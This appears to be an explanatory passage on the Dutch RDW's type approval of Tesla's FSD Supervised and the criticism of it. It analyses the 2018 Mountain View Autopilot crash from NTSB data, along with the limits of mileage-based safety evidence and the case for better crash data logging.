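RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the authority tested the system for more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected them, and compared them with data from recent Teslas without the system. It now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually.

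RDW's main argument is that the car monitors its driver closely. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. In April, RDW said this made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. In June, after a parliamentary debate, it made the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe".

Critics object to the secrecy and to particular features. ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* asks RDW to publish its evidence, especially evidence of any benefit beyond that of the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that EU law already requires. RDW replies that it can't always disclose details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that a committee could decide behind closed doors on the basis of one national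 approval. According to Vimal's *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software* (2026), Sweden's transport administration wanted the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found the safety evidence thinner than Tesla claims. The system also has prominent supporters, including Germany's transport minister, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026).

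RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents", a term it does not define. Under the 3/n rule, this rules out rates above one incident per 8 million kilometres, if the kilometres are independent, but fatal motorway crashes can be as rare as one per 662 million kilometres. The record also covers the driver and the system together, so if the system steers towards a barrier and the driver corrects it, the record may contain no incident. To judge the system itself, outsiders would need the number of such corrections and the evidence that ETSC has asked RDW to publish.

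### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. The barrier stood at the end of the gore, a triangle of pavement between the highway lane and a left exit. Tesla's Autopilot was controlling the car, using a lane-keeping function called Autosteer and a cruise control that follows the vehicle ahead. The NTSB reconstructed the last ten seconds from data stored in the car.

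| Time before impact | Distance to barrier | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | More than 171 m | The car follows another at 64 to 66 mph |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Autosteer turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, and the car detects no force from the driver's hands |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | The car is in the middle of the gore, no longer detects a vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate from 62 mph |
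| 0 s | 0 m | The car hits the barrier without any braking, evasive steering or collision warning |

If 15 degrees at the steering wheel turn the front wheels by one degree, the error is less than 0.4 degrees at the front wheels. At 65 miles per hour, holding the wheels at that angle would move a car with a three-metre wheelbase 0.67 metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds.

The data settled several questions. Autosteer turned the car, and the driver did nothing to correct it, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. The car accelerated because he had set the cruise control to 75 miles per hour, and the system returns to the set speed when no vehicle is ahead. The emergency braking did not react because Tesla had designed it to detect vehicles, not barriers.

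Investigators could not explain the steering in the same way. The line between the car's own lane and the gore was worn, while the line on the far side of the gore was clearer. Tesla's engineers suggested that Autosteer had briefly lost track of its lane, had followed the stronger line, or both. The sun was also shining towards the camera from slightly left of straight ahead. Investigators who drove through four days later found only minor glare and could see the lines, but this does not establish what the software detected. The NTSB attributed the wrong steering angle to limitations of the vision software, but wrote that "an exact reason is not known".

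Unlike PilotNet, Autosteer detected lane markings as a separate step, so a record of the lines it had detected might have shown where the error began. The NTSB's list of recorded quantities includes speed, steering angle, acceleration and the distance to the car ahead, but no camera images or detected lines. With the images, Tesla could have rerun the same software on the originals and on edited copies, with the worn line repaired or the sun removed, to see whether the steering changed. It could also have run the next software version on the images as a first test of whether that version made the same error. The NTSB could not say whether Tesla's later changes would have prevented the crash.

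A checker like the one in Certified Control might have helped. If the gore widens evenly, it was only about 2.2 metres wide where the car was in the middle of it, while the highway's lanes are at least 3.5 metres wide. A rule requiring a normal distance between lane lines would have rejected the gore as a lane there. But this rule is easy to choose in hindsight, and the car was already less than four seconds from the barrier at that point.

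The driver had already complained about this location. The NTSB reviewed 15 days of data from his morning drives and found that Autosteer had also turned left near what appeared to be the same gore on 27 February and 19 March. Each time he steered back within two seconds. A black-box tester who knew the location could probably have reproduced the fault. If it occurs on two drives in 15, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 21 drives, although two events are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

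The car had received new software on 12 March, between the two earlier incidents. A clean record on the old version would no longer have applied after that update, but the old version's failure was still a good reason to test the new version at the same place. Tesla released another version two days later, but 13 attempts to send it to this car failed because of a poor connection. The crashed car was therefore running different software from cars that had received the update.

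Tesla instructed drivers not to use Autosteer where lane markings were faded, but the software worked on any road where it could detect markings. Tesla told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain don't apply to such systems because the driver decides where to use them. The NTSB rejected this argument because it relies on drivers being attentive at all times. It also found that measuring force on the steering wheel is a poor way to tell whether a driver is paying attention. The eye monitoring that RDW cites addresses this weakness, but it doesn't make steering errors less likely.

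The NTSB called for a standard set of data that investigators can retrieve after a crash, because most event recorders don't log when a driver-assistance system was active. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (Avenoso, 2026) argues that crash investigation and public access to information in Europe have not kept up with these systems. The UN regulation's data-storage requirement covers only automated driving systems, so it would not apply to a supervised system like the one in Mountain View.
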